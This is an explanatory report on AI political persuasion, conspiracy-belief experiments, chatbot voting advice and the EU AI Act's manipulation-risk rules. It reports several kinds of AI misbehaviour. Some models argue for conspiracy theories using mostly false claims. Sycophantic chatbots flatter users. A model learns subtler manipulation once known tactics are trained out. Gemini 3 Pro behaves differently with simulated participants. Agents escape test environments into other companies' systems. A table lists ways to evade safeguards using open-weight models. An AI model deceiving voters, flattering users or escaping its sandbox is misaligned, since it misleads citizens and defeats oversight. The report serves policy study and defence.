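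On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with the list. Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution while facts were scarce and asked people what would change their minds, which is a better model of democratic conversation than making 25 factual claims in nine minutes.

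The longer-term results were less clear. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the AI were less likely to think the truth about the new attempt would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on suspicions about an attack on a Michigan church, though participants' general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In separate experiments by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version, with its safeguards, had about the same effects. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger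 and more informative than the arguments against it.

The truth had some advantages. With the unprotected model, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A correction straight after the misleading conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people more sceptical than when they started. The last experiment compared newer models that had permission to invent evidence:

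| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions. So dialogue with AI can make citizens better informed, but whether it does depends on who instructs the model and what the developer has trained it to refuse. These participants had all chosen a theory they were undecided about, and firm sceptics might be much harder to mislead.

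### Equal influence and money

Every citizen has one vote, but few can afford to campaign for other people's votes. If AI systems that persuade better than anyone in the country are available for hire, rich people and organisations could buy more influence over everyone else's opinions than advertising has ever given them.

The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) argues the opposite, that AI strengthens everyone who uses it, good or bad. A foreign intelligence service can write in a language its staff don't speak. But a challenger with little money can produce campaign material that used to require professionals, and use AI "volunteers" to talk to voters. Rival campaigns can rent the same models, and a small free model can be nearly as persuasive with the right training. If both sides use AI equally well and reach the same number of people, much of the effect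 should cancel out.

The last condition is the difficult one to meet, because most of the cost of an AI conversation is in finding someone to talk to. If one campaign can pay for 200,000 conversations and its rival for 20,000, a method that persuades one person in 50 gains them 4,000 and 400 votes, a gap of 3,600. If both switch to an AI that persuades one in ten, they gain 20,000 and 2,000 votes, and the gap grows to 18,000, so the richer campaign gains more from the AI even though both use the same technology.

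According to this argument, AI amplifies an old inequality, but there is little sign of that so far. Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms and lost heavily. The argument would be much stronger if a developer let only one side use its most persuasive model.

### Arguments that opponents never hear

In a public debate, opponents look for flaws in each other's claims, which helps even voters who don't have time to check anything themselves. Opponents can't do this for a private conversation between a voter and an AI system, because they never see it.

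Suppose a city is voting on a new tram line, and the campaign's chatbot tells drivers that no parking spaces will be removed but tells cyclists that a cycle lane will replace the parking. Voters could see the contradiction if both promises were on posters, but in 50,000 private chats neither group sees what the other was told, and nobody can hold the campaign to either promise after the vote.

Voters can always ask another chatbot for the opposing case, but this helps only people who are already suspicious, so it is a limited defence of AI campaigning.

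Mock social media posts collected by Costello and colleagues suggest that falsehoods would spread less than corrections. After the AI had argued against a theory, the share of people who would publicly post against it rose by 22.2 percentage points. After Claude or Grok had argued for one, the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though belief had risen by more than 20 points on a separate scale. But people can still act on a false belief in a secret ballot, and if they keep it to themselves, better-informed neighbours have no chance to correct it.

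This argument depends less than the other three on AI being unusually persuasive, because even a mediocre message does more harm when nobody can answer it. Nobody has shown that campaigns are making contradictory promises through chatbots, but detecting this would require leaked instructions or a comparison of many voters' chats.

### A few companies between voters and politics

A handful of companies make the chatbots that most people use. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) points out that an owner could use its chatbot to promote a party. It adds that the US government could use orders or legislation to interfere in other countries' elections, because many of these companies are American. According to VCU News, people would find it hard to see or contest such control.

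Newspaper owners have long had similar power, but readers usually know a paper's political leaning, while chatbot users may not suspect any bias. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* reports that in one survey, over 75% of respondents perceived AI-generated information as neutral.

Competition limits this power to some extent. People can switch chatbots or compare the answers of several, and the models don't all lean the same way. The power also depends on how many people rely on chatbots. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits.

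There is no good evidence that an owner has changed the result of an election through a chatbot. But concentrated control of chatbots can be a problem even before anyone abuses it, because citizens then depend on the owner's restraint. Relying on governments to prevent abuse has its own risk. The New Republic reports that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. Such a policy could deter companies from secretly slanting answers, but it would also let officials appointed by a president decide which answers count as ideological.

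### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Voters who ask a chatbot for advice invite its influence themselves, but they are still a minority. In the Netherlands, de León, Votta and colleagues asked over 1,000 people how likely they were to seek such advice from AI; 77% thought it unlikely and 13% were unsure (*Don't ask AI for election advice*, 2025). Erikson reports that nearly 5% of UK voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections of May 2026. After the Scottish election that month, 7% of people in a University of Strathclyde survey reported using one to help them decide, rising to 13% of those aged 16 to 24. In the United States, 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). Political information is a broader category than voting advice, so this figure doesn't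 show that Americans are more likely to seek voting advice.

A bad answer can be an error, a bias or manipulation, and a single answer rarely shows which. If a chatbot gives voters a registration deadline that is a week too late, that is an *error*. If it gets the deadline wrong more often in districts that favour one party, that is a *bias*, even if nobody planned it. If a campaign has paid to have the chatbot give the wrong date so that fewer of its opponents' supporters vote, that is *manipulation*. To tell these apart, researchers have to repeat the question, vary who is asking, and find out what instructions the chatbot was given and what its training rewarded.

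**Errors before the midterms.** In October 2026 the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions that voters ask. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting procedures, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that the researchers had sent some of their questions through a programming interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had got similar results on the ordinary website.

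These figures don't show how many people missed a deadline, since voters may check elsewhere or already know the date. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) reports that election officials and AI experts rated more than half of chatbots' answers inaccurate, but that test used different methods and older models, so comparing the results doesn't show a trend.

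Some errors in AI answers could also damage a candidate. Before the Scottish election, the think tank Demos spent a day testing five AI tools, including ChatGPT and Grok. Local Government Lawyer reports that the answers included an invented expenses scandal, a candidate who did not exist and a wrong election date.

**Bias in the Netherlands.** Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids, which match people's answers to party positions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. If the test cases had been spread evenly among the 15 parties, these two would have come first about 13% of the time. Some parties, such as the Christian Democratic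 CDA, almost never came first, even when the answers fed to the chatbot matched their positions exactly, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt*.

This looks more like bias than manipulation. An owner who wanted to influence the election would be unlikely to promote two parties at opposite ends of the political spectrum. A more likely cause is that chatbots struggle to distinguish parties with similar programmes, as an expert told Euronews (2025), and so recommend the best-known party on each side. In a second test, before the municipal elections of March 2026, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Erikson attributes this to a lack of information about local parties. Both problems disadvantage small parties and the voters whose views they match best.

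**Recommendations on request.** NPR also asked five chatbots for recommendations in New York races while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative. All of them declined at first, but when the reporters wrote that they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates who fitted their views. Such lists may help people who would otherwise choose a candidate by name alone, whereas existing voting aids mostly attract educated people who already follow politics. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026, and Erikson objects that the ban removes this benefit along with the risks.

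### Doubting people who are genuine

AI can also do harm without persuading anyone. Once people know that a machine can produce a convincing message, they may stop believing genuine ones. A minister who was recorded taking a bribe can claim that the recording is fake, an advantage often called the "liar's dividend". An elected representative who receives thoughtful letters from 500 constituents about a hospital may ignore them, suspecting that one person wrote them all with a chatbot.

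Evidence that concern about fakes makes people distrust genuine content is limited. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*, a survey of 2,005 UK adults in spring 2026, found growing public concern about misinformation and trust in online content. But people can worry about fakes without rejecting genuine content, and some extra caution is healthy. To measure the harm, researchers would have to show people a mixture of real and AI-made messages, warn only half of the participants about fakes, and test whether the warning also lowered belief in the real messages. Even then, the results may be a poor guide to how people read messages at home, because everyone in the study would be looking for fakes.

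People may also distrust the wrong sources. In the conspiracy experiments, people trusted AI more after it had misled them, so some voters could come to doubt letters from their neighbours while believing their chatbot.

### A narrower range of opinion

If millions of people consult the same few models, their opinions may become more alike even if the average stays the same. For example, five voters might rate their support for a tax at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If a chatbot moved each of them a fifth of the way towards 5, their ratings would become 1.8, 3.4, 5, 6.6 and 8.2. The average would still be 5, so a study of average opinion would find no effect, but the gap between the lowest and highest ratings would have shrunk from 8 points to 6.4.

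There is some evidence of such a pull. A *Financial Times* analysis, excerpted in The Living Library, found that Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. On average, all of them drew hardliners on both sides away from extreme views, even when they had information about the user's politics. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis's methods "at best, questionable". A pull during a conversation also doesn't show a lasting change in anyone's views.

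*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that chatbots entrench what people already believe by agreeing with them. It cites a finding that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' views almost 50% more than other people do. If the paper is right, society could keep its variety of opinion while each person hears less of it. The Dutch test suggests another possibility, that chatbots strengthen two opposite camps and voters lose sight of the parties between them.

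Whether a narrower range of opinions is bad depends on which opinions disappear. Few people would object to losing the belief that vaccines cause autism. But votes for women and the abolition of slavery were once fringe causes, and a model that always nudged people towards the middle would have nudged them away from both. Researchers would need to track the full range of opinions for years, among similar people who do and don't use chatbots, to see which kinds are disappearing.

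### Showing that an election result changed

To show that AI had changed an election result, investigators would have to establish how many voters it reached, how they would otherwise have voted, and whether the net change was larger than the winning margin.

In an election with a million votes and a winning margin of 10,000, just over 5,000 net switches to the runner-up would reverse the result, because each switch narrows the lead by two votes. If 100,000 voters used a slanted assistant, it would have to cause more than 5% of them to switch. Kalla's stealth chatbot moved people by about 1 point on a policy question. If that effect carried over to votes, about 1,000 of these voters would switch, which is too few to reverse the result but roughly enough to erase a lead of 2,000.

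A company's chat logs could show who received slanted answers, but not how those people would have voted without those answers, and the secret ballot hides how they did vote. Asking people whether a chatbot influenced them is unreliable too. In the survey that XYZ describes, nearly one in five respondents reported changing their opinion on an issue or a politician after using a chatbot. But some of them may have learned something true, and people who didn't notice the influence would have answered no.

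The most convincing evidence would come from a company that happened to send a slanted update to a random half of its users before polling day, because researchers could then survey both halves about their votes and compare them. Arranging this for a study would be unethical, but a company might do it by accident while testing a new version. If a slant reached some regions a week before others, researchers could make a rougher comparison, but regional results vary for so many other reasons that an effect of half a percentage point would be hard to detect. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik expects evidence to be most informative on less prominent issues, where opinions may move furthest. An obscure local referendum may therefore provide better evidence than a presidential race.

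Courts and election authorities have to rule on disputed elections within weeks. They can often establish that a campaign hid its spending or used fake accounts, as the Romanian authorities alleged, and they can punish this without knowing how many votes it changed. But the uncertainty about votes also helps losing candidates who refuse to accept the result, because the winner can't disprove a claim that chatbots caused a narrow defeat.

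## How developers and regulators test for the risk and try to reduce it

The EU relies heavily on tests that developers run before they release a model, because it is hard to show after an election that a chatbot changed the result. The Code of Practice has one procedure for all four of its listed risks, so developers have to assess the risk of manipulation in much the same way as the risk of biological weapons.

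### One model's path through the Code

Under the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reprints, a company that wants to release a new model in the EU first writes a *framework*. This document explains how the company assesses risks, how much risk it accepts and who is responsible. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before the release and give an unredacted copy to the European Commission's AI Office.

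The company then writes *risk scenarios*, which describe how harm could occur. In one, a campaign's contractor might use the model to talk to 300,000 undecided voters in the week before a vote. In another, the company's assistant might learn, from the ratings users give it, to confirm their suspicions about their families. The company would test the first scenario with a persuasion experiment and the second by searching through long conversations with distressed users.

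Testers have to bring out the model's full abilities, using methods at least as good as a realistic attacker's. For the campaign scenario, they might instruct the model to use many facts, the approach that worked best in the British experiments, and use a reward model to pick its most persuasive replies. A company that only asked its model to be persuasive would underestimate the risk. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. That minimum may be enough to measure immediate effects, but it is too short to question participants again a month later.

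The company uses the results to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, either in numbers or with a word such as "moderate". It also checks the model against limits it has set in its framework. If the risk is too high, the company has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The company justifies its decision in a report to the AI Office. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The second exception could matter for manipulation, since few groups have run large persuasion experiments.

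After release, the company monitors the model, for example by collecting complaints or analysing conversations in ways that protect privacy. It must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

Once the company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber breach and ten for a death. It has fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, the categories that would cover most manipulation. The report has to cover when the incident began, whom it harmed and what led to it. A company could give these details about a user whose delusions its chatbot had encouraged until he needed hospital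 treatment, but it would struggle to give them about a slant in its chatbot's answers that moved a third of the electorate by one point.

### Why manipulation is hard to divide into tiers

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires companies to define measurable *risk tiers*, which are levels of ability that call for particular safeguards. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Companies must set tiers for the four listed risks, including manipulation, even though nobody knows where the manipulation tiers should be. For most other risks, they can use a different kind of limit if tiers are unsuitable.

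A cyber tier could be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. A weapons tier could be the ability to guide a student through a laboratory step that she fails without the model's help. Testers can see whether the model succeeded, and success has a fairly clear link to the harm. Opinion change has no such dividing line, because a model that moves people by 10 points differs only in degree from one that moves them by 9.

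The result also depends heavily on the test. In Kalla's experiment, an open conversation shifted answers by 21 points, while eight weeks of passing arguments shifted them by 1. A developer would have to decide which figure describes its model's ability.

A tier would also have to consider reach, which depends on how many people use a model rather than on what the model can do. In the earlier worked example, the slanted assistant's 1-point effect moved more voters than the 21-point effect because far more people used the assistant. A tier based only on persuasive ability would rank these two risks the wrong way round. The Code lets companies add risk estimates to their tiers, but before release a developer can only guess how many people will use a model, especially if other companies build products on it.

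In text conversations, the best models have already outperformed professional canvassers and champion debaters. A company that defined its tiers by human performance would therefore have to set the next one somewhere above the best human persuaders, with no experience of how such a model would affect a population.

Even a clear risk tier would be expensive to test. Suppose the threshold were an average shift of 10 points. A test with 1,100 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so a model that scored 9 could have a true shift above the threshold. The Code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty. New training can also change the result, as with the two versions of GPT-4o that differed by 3.50 points. Using simulated participants would be cheaper than repeating a large experiment after every update, but Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues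 at least twice as often with them as with real people.

Lowering a model's persuasion score may also make the model less useful, because explaining evidence badly and failing to answer objections make it both less persuasive and worse at teaching.

### What the signatories discussed in 2026

According to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, companies that signed the Code discuss how to apply it in a taskforce that is chaired by the AI Office and began with 29 signatories. In March 2026 they discussed how to write realistic manipulation scenarios. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that they considered chatbots, other applications and AI-generated content that spreads widely. Testing a chatbot requires conversations, while a test of widespread content might show people many short posts without telling them the source.

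They also considered combining different companies' forecasts of when models will reach higher levels of risk. They left the methods for further work and, as far as CADE reports, produced no common scenario. Until there is one, two companies can both report that their models passed a manipulation test even though they tested different things.

In July the taskforce discussed the *marginal-risk* clauses in some companies' frameworks. These clauses may let a company go further than it otherwise would because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe model. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Companies could be tempted to apply such a clause to manipulation risks, because persuasive models are already widely available.

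### How five developers treat manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels, which are levels of ability that could enable severe harm without safeguards. Under the April revision of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the harmful manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

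The April revision added lower levels, for significant but less severe harm, to two other areas of risk but not to manipulation. A model that falls short of the single manipulation level automatically counts as acceptable on this risk, even if it could slightly influence millions of people. The level also covers only misuse, so Google's other policies cover an assistant that flatters its users without anyone intending it.

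Google recommends only moderate protection against theft for models that reach the manipulation level, arguing that the harm would develop fairly slowly and that society could defend itself. This seems reasonable when compared with the risk from a model that helps build weapons, but it is less reassuring in the last week of an election campaign, when there is little time for a defence.

Google also sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level as an early warning, but the framework gives no figure for manipulation. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google reported that the model had not reached any critical level. In DeepMind's experiments, the same model persuaded far more people to switch investment funds than written cards did. The two results are consistent because the money was imaginary and moving it is not severe harm. But an outsider can't tell how much more persuasive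 the model would have to be before Google considered it dangerous.

In its original Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyber attacks, weapons and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version, which reserved tracking for risks that met several conditions, including that the harm be measurable, severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

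Treating persuasion differently has some support, because most changes of opinion fade within months, though any votes or payments they lead to remain. OpenAI also signed the Code, so it still has to assess manipulation and define tiers for it in the EU, regardless of which risks are on its own tracked list.

**Anthropic** acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, but considered the ability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. By signing the Code, it took on the same duty as OpenAI. Its study of 1.5 million conversations looked for signs that users had already been harmed, which a test of persuasive ability would miss.

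xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Signing commits a company to a procedure but doesn't guarantee how its models behave. For example, xAI's Grok 4 promoted conspiracy theories on request in experiments by Costello and colleagues.

Meta had not signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI when the taskforce began. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not manipulation. The AI Act still requires Meta to assess and reduce systemic risks from any model that falls under these rules. However, Meta can show that it complies in another way and doesn't have to use the tiers in the code's Measure 4.1.

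### Companies that judge themselves

A company that signs the Code writes the scenario, picks the test, sets the tier and decides whether its model has passed, so it could pass by choosing an easy test or a very high tier. In November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about this general problem. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the means to check those declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

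Google acknowledges in its framework that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". When Google decides whether a risky model is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. If every company reasoned this way, each could justify its release by citing the others' models.

Google's framework answers part of the criticism by describing internal legal, compliance and safety reviews and saying that the company may involve outside parties where appropriate. Google also argues that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. There is also a practical case for developers to do much of the testing, because they know how they trained a model and can study unreleased versions.

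These replies justify letting companies run tests, but not giving them the final say on the results. The Code's outside evaluators and random samples are a partial check. This check would be more useful for detecting manipulation if evaluators could also choose the scenarios, since a company that never tests long conversations will not find harm that develops in them.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

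The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

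The AI Office made its first formal requests for information in August, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored them after release. Both questions matter for manipulation as well as other risks.

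On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Relying on companies to report incidents should be even less reliable for manipulation, because a manipulative conversation may leave no trace outside the developer's own records, while a break-in leaves traces on somebody else's computer.

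The Commission is therefore trying to rely less on what companies tell it. It is building secure environments to test advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and can consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Staffing may be a constraint. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act.

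People who think a chatbot has manipulated them can't use the AI Office's complaints tool to challenge a developer's risk assessment, because the tool excludes the duties for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel, and insiders can report anonymously. Insiders may be the most useful source on manipulation because they can see the instructions and training goals that users can't.

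No enforcement step made public so far shows whether any developer's manipulation tests are good enough. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected regulators to issue more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year.

### What AI systems have to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake to label it. AI-generated content must carry marks that software can read, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Text that informs the public about matters of public interest must be disclosed as AI-written, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

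The 2026 amendments left most of these dates unchanged. "The bulk" of Article 50 has applied since 2 August, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. The main exception appears to be that generators already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that companies don't have to mark content they generated before August. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations signed a separate voluntary code on marking and labelling.

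These rules would forbid some of what the Zurich researchers did on Reddit, where AI accounts posed as people. They would do little for the retired nurse, because her assistant could comply with Article 50 by telling her it was an AI, without mentioning that its owner earned a commission on the bonds.

### How well the countermeasures work

Countermeasures can change the model before anyone uses it, limit how many people a message reaches, or influence how those people judge it. Anyone can download and change the parameters of an *open-weight* model, and someone who runs one on their own computers can avoid most controls that depend on the developer.

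| Countermeasure | Step it acts on | How someone with an open-weight model could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | How people judge a message | Leave the label off or remove the marks |
| Literacy warning | How people judge a message | Pose as a human, so that the warning seems irrelevant |
| Refusal training and usage policies | Whether the model produces the message | Retrain the model to comply, with no provider to close the account |
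| Limits on length and speed | How much information each conversation delivers | Remove the limits |
| Detection of coordinated accounts | Reach | Vary the accounts' text and timing, with no developer watching |
| Audits through real accounts | Discovery of slanted or personalised answers | Offer the chatbot only to chosen targets |
| Training against sycophancy | Influence that nobody intended | Retrain the model to keep users talking |

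Researchers have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Labels still matter when the deception is about who is speaking, as when the Zurich team's AI posed as a survivor of sexual violence.

*Literacy warnings* look more promising, because they tell people about possible motives. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested them in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals, then answered questions about housing and chose which of two organisations should receive $100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Only some participants saw a warning before the conversation. The AI usually argued against the participant's view.

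Across both experiments, the warning reduced how much people's views changed by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Telling people exactly which way the AI would argue worked no better than the general warning, though the second experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference. People's trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall measurably.

The result, which has not yet been peer reviewed, comes from people who read the warning just before talking to an AI that was trying to persuade them. It doesn't show whether they would still notice the warning after seeing it every day for a year. It also doesn't show whether they became better at spotting bad arguments or just more resistant to all arguments. General resistance could also make an AI less persuasive when it gives accurate advice about vaccines.

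*Refusal training* can work well on some models. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote, but the safeguards on the older GPT-4o made almost no difference. A model that refused every one-sided argument would also be useless to a student preparing for a debate. *Usage policies* have a similar difficulty, because the developer has to work out what a customer is using the model for. OpenAI has found and closed down several influence operations, but its reports can't show how many it missed.

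*Limits on length and speed* reduced the AI's persuasiveness to about that of coached debaters. They would also make answers worse for anyone who wanted a detailed explanation. A developer could apply the limits only to political conversations, but the assistant would then be least informative when voters asked about an election. Nobody has tested whether users would accept this or switch to another chatbot.

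Detecting coordinated accounts limits reach, but it can come too late. TikTok's count of the accounts that supported Georgescu came only after the Romanian court had annulled the election, and Reddit moderators missed the Zurich accounts for months. Detection is still useful because even an operator with an open-weight model needs accounts on a platform that somebody else controls.

*Audits through real accounts* can find slants that ordinary tests miss, as the Princeton team's audit did. An audit protects people only once the company or the public acts on it, but regular audits could discourage owners from secretly steering their chatbots. The Code guarantees outside evaluators access to models, but not to the accounts of users with months of stored memories, so researchers still depend on volunteers, who may differ from the people most at risk.

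*Training against sycophancy* targets influence that nobody intended. The best models in the Meta study hardly ever agreed inappropriately, but the experiments by Williams and colleagues show that a model can learn subtler manipulation when developers remove the kind they know about. A company that earns more when people stay longer also has a reason to keep some of the flattery.

The EU's model rules may not cover an operator who starts with a small model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the small Llama model that matched a commercial system in the British experiments almost certainly used far fewer. Limiting such a model's influence would be mainly up to the platforms where its operator looked for an audience and the people the model talked to.
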